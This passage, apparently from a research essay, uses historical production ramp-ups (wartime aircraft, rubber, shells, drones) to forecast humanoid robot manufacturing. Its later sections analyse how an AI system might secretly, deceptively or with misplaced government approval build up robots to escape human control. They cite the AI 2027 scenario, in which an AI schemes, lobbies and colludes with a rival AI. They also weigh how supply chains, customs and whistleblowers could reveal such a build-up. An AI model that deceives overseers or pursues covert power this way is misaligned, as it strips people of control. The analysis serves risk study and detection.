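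The argument for humanoids rests partly on mass production. Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, who says the choice is between millions of kinds of robot for unique tasks and one humanoid for millions of tasks. A single design would suit a converted car factory, much as Reuther's plan depended on building one type of fighter in enormous numbers. But manufacturers could also build specialized robots from shared parts. They could make one arm and one wheeled base in large quantities and fit different tools to them, as the wartime air forces used common engines and radios in different planes.

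Lee expects most automation to work roughly this way. Specialized machines would do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and a person would carry parts to them, unload the truck or make repairs. If each machine replaced most of one person's work, one worker could serve 20 to 100 of them. Ten million machines would then need 100,000 to 500,000 workers on site.

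## Production ramp-ups that lacked some wartime conditions

For American aircraft makers, public money, central control of materials and a halt in civilian production all came within about two years of each other, so their record alone can't show how much each condition helped. Other industries have had to grow quickly with only some of these conditions. Since 2022, for example, the United States and Europe have tried to make many more artillery shells while their civilian economies carried on as usual.

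### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compare six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product. For each, they estimate the annual output multiplier before and after the shock. A multiplier of 1.25 means output grew 25 percent a year. The doubling times and ratios in the table follow from their multipliers.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Ratio of multipliers |
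| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months | 1.2 |
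| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière's headline range of 1.4 to 2.2 times excludes the highest and lowest of their six cases, rubber (4.7) and drones (1.2), although their summary names Ukrainian drones as an example.

The ratio is also an awkward measure of acceleration. It shows American tank production speeding up much more than drone production, even though doubling time fell by a bit over a third for tanks and by more than 60 percent for drones. The choice of measure matters for humanoids because their production may already be growing fast when a shock arrives. American tanks are the only case in the table with fast growth beforehand, and some of that growth was probably early rearmament.

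### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155-millimeter artillery shell is a well-proven design. The United States was making roughly 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to an Inspector General's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output therefore grew about 26 percent a year.

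The Army's forecasts were too optimistic almost to the end. In June 2025, when output was 40,000 shells a month, the Army still expected to miss its deadline by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). A month later, Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that output had been at that level for nearly a year. In February 2026, an Army official put the monthly figure at 56,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 36,000 that the Inspector General gave a month later, unless the official meant capacity rather than output.

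The slowest step was making the steel bodies of the shells, as Army Times (2026) reported. Four plants were supposed to supply them:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

For the new plant at Mesquite, the contractor, a division of General Dynamics, bought equipment designed for an older 155-millimeter shell and tried to adapt it to make a slightly longer and heavier one. According to the Inspector General's account, quoted by Altman (2026) in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, the old equipment was available, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than buying machines for the new shell. They knew they were accepting an "unproven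 production process". The contractor had 20 years of experience making shell bodies at Scranton, and the Army had put $469 million into the new plant.

Switching machines from one shell to a slightly larger one is a far smaller change than switching from cars to robots. One failure isn't enough to conclude that conversion usually goes wrong, and Ford's conversion eventually worked. But Mesquite supports the objection to Reuther's plan that two machines with the same name may not be able to make the same part. The Army now plans on 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and hopes for another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. General Dynamics is replacing the equipment, reportedly with $200 million of its own money. The other three plants were due to reach a combined 71,000 a month by September 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

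Europe appears to have grown much faster, although most of its figures are for capacity, not production. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in 2025 that Europe could make six times as many artillery rounds a year as it could two years earlier (Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*). That is a multiplier of about 2.4 a year, close to that of the American aircraft program by weight. The EU's target was also for capacity, at 2 million 155-millimeter shells a year, and the European Commission (2025) was funding gunpowder and explosives plants because shortages of either could leave shell factories idle. In February 2026, the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said production had passed 2 million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). If factories made that many shells,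 Europe met its target only a little late.

Companies still needed someone to promise to buy the shells. In December 2024, Kubilius said that higher production required long-term contracts, which were lacking (Diakonov (2024), in *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*). By November 2026, the German arms maker Rheinmetall had lowered its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million (Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026)). Its planned factory in Ukraine faced closure after more than two and a half years without making a shell (GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026)). France, however, had bought 50,000 shells from the arms maker KNDS and told it to expand one plant by 2029 so that it could make 150,000 a year, two and a half times as many as before (Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise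 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026)).

Russia had idle capacity, which Western countries mostly lacked. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, Russian production grew in 2022 and 2023 mainly because factories restarted unused lines, and later growth came from large investments. Russia made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025. That total covers more kinds of ammunition than the Western figures, so comparing them doesn't show how much faster Russia was.

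The American shell program had a proven design and plenty of public money, but its output grew more slowly than that of any wartime case in the table. Several other conditions were missing at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. No stop order freed forges or skilled workers from civilian production, few Americans were unemployed, and the United States was not fighting in Ukraine. There was also little central control. As late as November 2026, Congress's audit office found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

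### Why earlier orders mattered more than emergency money

Production of different American missiles varied widely in the same years, even though the same army was buying them and Congress was equally willing to pay. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, compares four guided missiles and concludes that orders placed before the war explain the difference. Production rose most for missiles that the Army had already been buying steadily.

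The Stinger, a shoulder-fired antiaircraft missile, entered service in 1981. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had not bought one for 18 years. Officials placed an order within 20 days of receiving the money. But parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer came to expect the first missiles in mid-2026 at the earliest, four years after the order.

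Production of the Javelin antitank missile, whose line was barely active before the war, rose by just 14 percent between 2022 and 2024. Its manufacturer had hoped to double production. Production of the newest Patriot air defense missile did double, although the Patriot is much more complex.

Loidolt did not choose the four missiles at random, and the Army may have ordered more of the missiles whose makers were already most capable. Still, the Stinger's problems clearly come from a production line that had stopped, which suggests that a proven design loses much of its value if nobody is making the product.

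Today's humanoid robots do little useful work, but the companies building them are training workers, finding suppliers and discovering faults. When a much better control program arrives, a company that already makes 20,000 robots a year should be able to expand production sooner than one that has only a finished design. Makers of robotic arms are even better placed, because they have been producing them in large numbers for decades.

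### Ukrainian drones

Pilots steer first-person-view drones by live video from an onboard camera. Ukrainian forces fit these drones with explosives and fly them into targets. Denain and Rivière report that production began in artisan workshops, with no traditional factories, but grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

The design made this possible. A basic drone is a light frame with four motors and propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small flight computer. The electronics and hobby industries already made all of these in quantity, many of them in China, so a workshop could buy the parts and assemble them on a bench, and nobody had to convert a car plant. Builders could also change the design from week to week because they had few expensive tools to alter. Most of the drones were meant to explode, so they had to work for only one flight.

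Production of these drones looks slow-growing in Denain and Rivière's table because the figure covers the whole world. It is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's growth from a few workshops to 2 million drones a year. At a multiplier of 1.32 a year, output rises only 2.3-fold in three years, so Ukraine would have needed to start at almost 900,000 drones a year to reach 2 million in that time. The multiplier is close to the 1.29 they find for production of all drones, so it may largely measure the ordinary drone market. Ukraine's own multiplier must have been far higher, and leaving drones out of the headline range was probably sensible.

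Robots with wheels and simple grippers could follow a similar path. Small companies could assemble them from standard motors, cameras and batteries, and many teams could try different designs at once. Humanoids are a worse fit because they need precision gears that no other industry buys in the necessary numbers, and they must last thousands of hours. Denain and Rivière's forecasts reflect this difference. They think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits.

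Imported parts also left Ukrainian builders dependent on foreign suppliers and governments. Workshops can avoid the delay of building a factory only because others have already built the factories that make the parts.

### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the United States' natural rubber imports, and the United States grew practically none of its own. Tires, aircraft and tanks all needed rubber. The ban on civilian cars helped limit demand, but to replace the lost supply the government had to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing.

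The synthetic rubber program had more public money and government direction than robot makers are likely to get. According to Denain and Rivière, building the industry from near zero still took four years. Once output began to rise, it multiplied by 4.65 a year, a rate that would increase it a hundredfold in three years. The multiplier is so high partly because production started so low. Reducer makers start from a much larger base, so they would find it harder to match.

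Bad decisions accounted for some of the four years. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that many people had foreseen the shortage. The government could have stockpiled natural rubber, planted guayule (a rubber-bearing shrub) or built synthetic plants, but by Pearl Harbor it had done little or nothing on all three. The paper puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, the official in charge of federal lending, who moved slowly on both the stockpile and the synthetic plants. Central control was part of the problem, because one cautious official could hold back a whole industry.

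With an earlier start, the country might have had enough synthetic rubber a year or more sooner. This matters for robots because companies can anticipate demand. Tesla and several gear makers are already building more capacity than today's robot market justifies. But nobody has started on every part, and a component that everyone overlooks until demand surges could take as long as rubber did.

### Humanoid production by the end of 2030

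Denain and Rivière use the six cases for one of their two forecasts of humanoid production. They assume a huge demand shock hits at the end of 2027 because robots become able to do most manual tasks. By then, humanoid production would be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Speeding up that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times for three years gives roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

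Their other forecast is based on the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts, especially reducers. Construction would take up much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. They consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Exceeding 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

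The lower forecast is the better supported one. The ratio method assumes that a shock can speed up an industry that already doubles every nine months by as much as one that was hardly growing. A simpler test is to start with 200,000 humanoids a year and apply the growth rate that each industry actually reached after its shock:

| Growth rate taken from | Humanoids a year after three years |
| --- | --- |
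| Drones | 0.5 million |
| Artillery shells | 1 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.4 million |
| US fighters | 4.4 million |
| US tanks | 18 million |
| Synthetic rubber | 20 million |

Four of the six results are below 5 million. The range is so wide that the cases are more useful for ruling out extreme forecasts than for choosing a number. They also amount to fewer than six independent cases, because four come from one war and two from another. The shell figure depends heavily on the period chosen. American output grew by about 50 percent a year until it reached 40,000 a month in 2024, but by only 26 percent a year if measured through March 2026. All six are also products whose output rose. If the Stinger were included, its growth rate for the first few years would be close to zero.

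The low end of Denain and Rivière's forecast is cautious in another way. If production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, with no shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, slightly more than the 3 million they call clearly achievable. They don't expect today's fast growth to last without a shock, because they regard it as an anomaly of a very small industry. For anyone who does expect it to last, 3 million is a forecast for ordinary times.

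None of these numbers account for AI management or for robots that build robots. Better management could probably improve on them. At Mesquite, though, officials understood the risk when they took it. They could have ordered standard machines as a backup, much as the wartime Army paid for the B-32 in case the B-29 failed. An AI planner might have required a backup, but the machines would still have taken time to build.

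## What a hidden or unauthorized robot build-up would lose

The wartime aircraft plants, the shell factories and Tesla's robot lines all had their governments' permission. People who study the risks of advanced AI also worry about robot production that an AI system directs for its own purposes, without the informed consent of the people and governments entitled to decide on it. Ajeya Cotra explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if AI systems killed everyone before they could run their own power plants and chip factories, they would soon shut down too, so they would first need robots that could do the work.

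An unauthorized build-up could be hidden, with factories that outsiders don't know about. It could be disguised, with factories in plain view and a false account of what the robots are for. Or governments could approve it because they wrongly trust the AI system in charge. The comparison with wartime production is weakest for a hidden build-up and strongest for an approved one.

### The five wartime conditions in each case

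| Wartime condition | Hidden | Disguised | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available workers | A few, all of them possible witnesses | Open hiring | Open hiring, with government help |
| Halted civilian production | None | Only plants whose owners agree to convert | Governments could order it |
| Protection from losses | Little for suppliers | Private guarantees | Private and public guarantees |
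| Central control of materials | None outside the project | Only ordinary contracts | Priority ratings and special rules |
| Proven designs | Existing designs, with little testing in use | Testing by customers | Testing on a large scale |

A hidden project could not issue stop orders, claim priority for gears or openly recruit toolmakers. Suppliers would have to decide whether to buy expensive machines for a customer that could not publicly promise to cover their losses. The project could still plan its own work well, and it could copy a robot that other companies had already debugged. But without customers, it would miss many of the faults that appear only in use.

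A disguised build-up would lose much less. A company that openly sold warehouse robots could hire, borrow and convert a car plant like any of its competitors, even if the AI system running it had other plans for the robots. It would therefore lose almost nothing compared with an ordinary commercial build-up, which already lacks stop orders and priority ratings. The main difficulty is that customers would own most of the robots and decide where they worked, so the AI system would have to control them through their software or keep a suspicious number for itself.

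### What 10,000 or a million robots would require

A build-up's size determines how long it could stay hidden. The table applies the production density, parts counts and staffing ratios from Denain and Rivière to three levels of annual output. The last row uses the planned staffing of Agility's RoboFab.

| | 10,000 humanoids a year | 100,000 a year | 1 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory floor space | 110,000 square feet | 1.1 million | 11 million |
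| Share of current world output of planetary and cycloidal reducers | 2 percent | 20 percent | 200 percent |
| Factory workers, low estimate | 40 to 120 | 400 to 1,200 | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| Factory workers at RoboFab's ratio | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

A plant for 10,000 robots a year would cover about two American football fields. Making a million a year would take two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and more reducers than the world now makes.

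The table's floor space estimate is probably too low for a project starting soon. At RoboFab's highest current output per square foot, even 10,000 robots a year would take 1.4 million square feet. The table also leaves out the people and buildings needed to make the parts.

As the industry grows, a robot build-up of a given size will use a smaller share of the world's reducers, so its unusual orders will be harder to notice. If world reducer output quadruples by 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider a reasonable minimum, a million humanoids a year would use half of it and 10,000 would use half a percent.

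Growth would also make a hidden build-up harder to conceal. A project that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output annually would pass a million a year in less than seven years. Even if robots built the new robots, each doubling would double the floor space, the electricity and the number of gears delivered.

### Who could see it

Robot production is much harder to hide than AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A robot maker needs machine tools, metal, magnets and dozens of precision gears for every humanoid.

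Satellites would be less useful for finding robot factories than for finding data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how outsiders estimate the capacity of very large data centers from satellite images and permits. This works because the chips give off so much heat that they need enormous cooling equipment, which is visible from above. A robot assembly plant has nothing comparable, so an image would show the building's size but might not show whether it made robots or washing machines.

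Suppliers would have better information. A project making 10,000 humanoids a year would need 60,000 planetary reducers, and the company selling them would normally want to know about such a large customer. If the project tried to buy enough for a million, every robot maker in the world would notice gears becoming scarce and expensive. Toolmakers would also notice, from the orders for gear-grinding machines.

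Governments could use customs data to track reducers, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests doing for key components of large computing facilities. China already reviews exports of the rare earths that strong magnets need, so its licensing officials might learn of a large foreign motor order before the government of the factory's own country did.

The same report lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. They may be the best source of information about a small factory, because they can see what it makes. A factory that ran with very few people would have fewer witnesses, though somebody would still have to build it and deliver the parts. The report also warns that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. Efforts to detect hidden factories probably have the same limit. Governments might well miss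 a factory that made 10,000 robots a year, but a hidden network of factories making a million a year is hard to imagine while gear output remains anywhere near today's level.

### How many robots an AI-run economy needs

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI-run economy would still need. Lee doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions, while Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough. But Cotra's low figure assumes millions of robots, because Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, counting both robots and people.

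Today's AI systems depend on far more people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain them, and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. If the number is 30 million, replacing those people would take 30 million robots that each did one person's job, or 5 million that each did the work of six, as in Forethought's optimistic example. Even 5 million is probably too few, since a robot at a mine in Chile can't spend its spare hours repairing a power line in Texas.

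Ten thousand robots of the optimistic kind, a number that a project might plausibly hide, would do the work of 60,000 people. That is enough to staff several large factories, but it is less than 3 percent of the American aircraft industry's workforce in late 1943 and far too few to run an economy. A million robots would do the work of 6 million people, nearly three times that workforce. They could begin to run an economy, but they would be very hard to hide.

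Cotra's low figure for people still matters, because AI systems that needed only hundreds or thousands of humans might get enough help from a few defectors or people they had coerced. They would have to keep the cooperation of a large part of society if they needed a million. Lee adds that an economy needing only a thousand bodies could make do with robots that broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them.

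Self-sufficiency may also be the wrong threshold. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. In that case, a shortage of robots would protect people from being replaced but would not guarantee that they stayed in charge.

### What secret arms programs achieved

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines, tanks or an air force, but the German military secretly worked on all three. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, the naval captain Walther Lohmann controlled about $30 million of secret funds between 1923 and 1927. That is roughly a hundredth of what the United States later spent on the B-29. The money paid for the design of a submarine, several successful aircraft prototypes and flight training for about a dozen young naval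 officers a year.

The German army produced little more. In 1928 the government approved a five-year armament program costing 350 million marks, but by the spring of 1931 the army had only ten tanks, all still in testing. Large-scale rearmament began after Hitler took power in 1933 and made it the government's top priority. He announced it in 1935, when it was already well under way.

Germany could not mass-produce weapons in secret in the 1920s, but it could design and test them and train people, which gave it a head start when it began to expand openly. The CIA account calls the secret submarine and aircraft projects extremely important for the later navy and air force. A hidden robot project could be dangerous in the same way, because it might make few robots but solve the problems with hands and gears that would otherwise delay a later, larger build-up.

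Lohmann's work was discovered through a film company that was still losing money after he had secretly given it more than $2.5 million. Kurd Wenkel, a Berlin financial journalist, noticed the company's finances and exposed the connection in August 1927, with help from a former director who had resigned in disgust. Wenkel knew nothing of the submarines. Similarly, an accountant or a disappointed investor might be the first to question a hidden robot factory.

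German rearmament continued after the exposure. The cabinet put pressure on Wenkel's newspaper, asked party leaders to keep quiet and forced Lohmann to retire. Secret spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The foreign press missed the treaty violations, and according to the CIA account, leaders in London and Paris probably chose to ignore them. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison because his magazine had revealed that the military was secretly building an air force.

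The Soviet biological weapons program was far larger. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted about two more decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the program's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

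The Soviet biological weapons program had laboratories, factories and a workforce as large as a major industrial company's, yet people outside the country argued for years about whether it existed. This is a serious warning against assuming that somebody would notice a large program and stop it, although germs are much easier to make in a closed plant than robots, since a small amount can do enormous harm and the makers don't need millions of precision parts from abroad.

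The American atomic bomb project was even larger, with more than 100,000 workers at its peak. Its new towns and factories were easy to see, but few of the workers knew what they were helping to make. Because the government backed the project, it could also claim scarce materials through the wartime rationing system.

In all these programs, a state supplied money, punished people who talked and explained away leaks. An AI system could get the same help by working secretly with one government, but not if it hid its factory from every government. The historical cases are therefore much better evidence about a build-up that one state hides from others than about one that an AI system hides from everybody.

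This record leaves out programs that nobody discovered, so it can't show what share of secret programs come to light. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that an older inspection system, focused on nuclear sites that countries had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The known weapons programs connected with the undeclared sites all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) likewise expresses high confidence in checking declared stockpiles but says undeclared weapons could exist.

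The gap probably matters more for small programs than for large ones. A factory system that secretly made millions of machines would leave buildings, former workers and a lot of hardware for investigators to find. Forecasts remain uncertain, and *Additional research for Plan A*, which deals with covert AI projects, calls its own model a best guess and reports that many team members had different intuitions.

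### How governments might approve the build-up

An AI system that governments trust does not need to hide its factories. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American system called Agent-5 secretly works toward its own goals. It could perhaps attempt an open coup, but people might still shut it down, so it gains power through useful advice, office politics and lobbying, and mostly follows the rules.

According to *AI 2027*, its scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, many officials already want to believe that the system is safe, and they are afraid of falling behind China. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing, and the two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

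Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive most rules and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and other countries welcome new ones because the early investors have become so rich.

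Almost none of the evidence that could reveal a hidden factory would help if governments had approved the factories and the AI system was concealing what it intended to do later. Satellites would show the approved factories, gear makers would know exactly who their customer was, and inspectors could count every robot and find the number correct. Parts orders would not reveal the system's intentions either.

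Other arguments make approval plausible. Binder points out that a state or country that banned robots would lose the factories and profits to other places, and concludes that "Someone would say yes". In an economy that doubles every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the output. A government that believed this would be reluctant to wait for proof that the AI was safe. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage. Such a regime could close car plants with less debate than the US Congress needed over aircraft contracts in 1940.

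Approval is not automatic. Even in *AI 2027*, an employee leaks a warning about Agent-5's predecessor, the public is furious, and the committee overseeing the company votes only 6 to 4 to keep using the system. Two changed votes would have given a majority for stopping, and the scenario has an alternative ending in which the company slows down. But a hidden build-up has to deceive everybody for years, while an approved one has to satisfy a few powerful people who already have reasons to say yes. If an unauthorized build-up ever became large, it would most likely do so by gaining official approval.

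### What approval would leave unsolved

Approval would restore most of what the wartime governments provided. Officials in the zones could give robot makers priority for materials, guarantee suppliers against losses and order car plants to convert. Displaced office workers would supply much of the labor. An approved build-up could even be better off than wartime industry, because it would have much more private money and a planner that understood every factory.

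A hidden or unauthorized build-up would still have to obtain the parts. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* come to 12 million a year. If these were all humanoids like the one in Denain and Rivière's calculation, they would need 24 times the current world output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Growth on that scale is within the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible over about three years, but the zones have at most about one year. The scenario's robots come in many types, and some would need far fewer reducers. If the average robot needed a quarter as many, output would still have to grow sixfold, while other factories kept buying reducers for their own machines.

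The designs would also be new and unproven, since *AI 2027* describes Agent-5's designs as generations ahead of existing ones. Like Boeing with the B-29, the zones would be building an unfamiliar product in unfamiliar factories, but on a tighter schedule. Better simulation would remove many faults before production, but permission from two governments would not shorten endurance tests.

These delays would also give people more time to discover the deception. *AI 2027* expects the zones to grow faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy, but people could cut off that trade while the zones still needed outside gears, magnets and machine tools. The AI system would have to keep people's trust until the zones could make everything themselves. People would also have to act on what they discovered, and governments that relied on the zones for their defense would have a reason to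 dismiss a warning, much as the German cabinet hushed up the Lohmann scandal to protect a program it supported.
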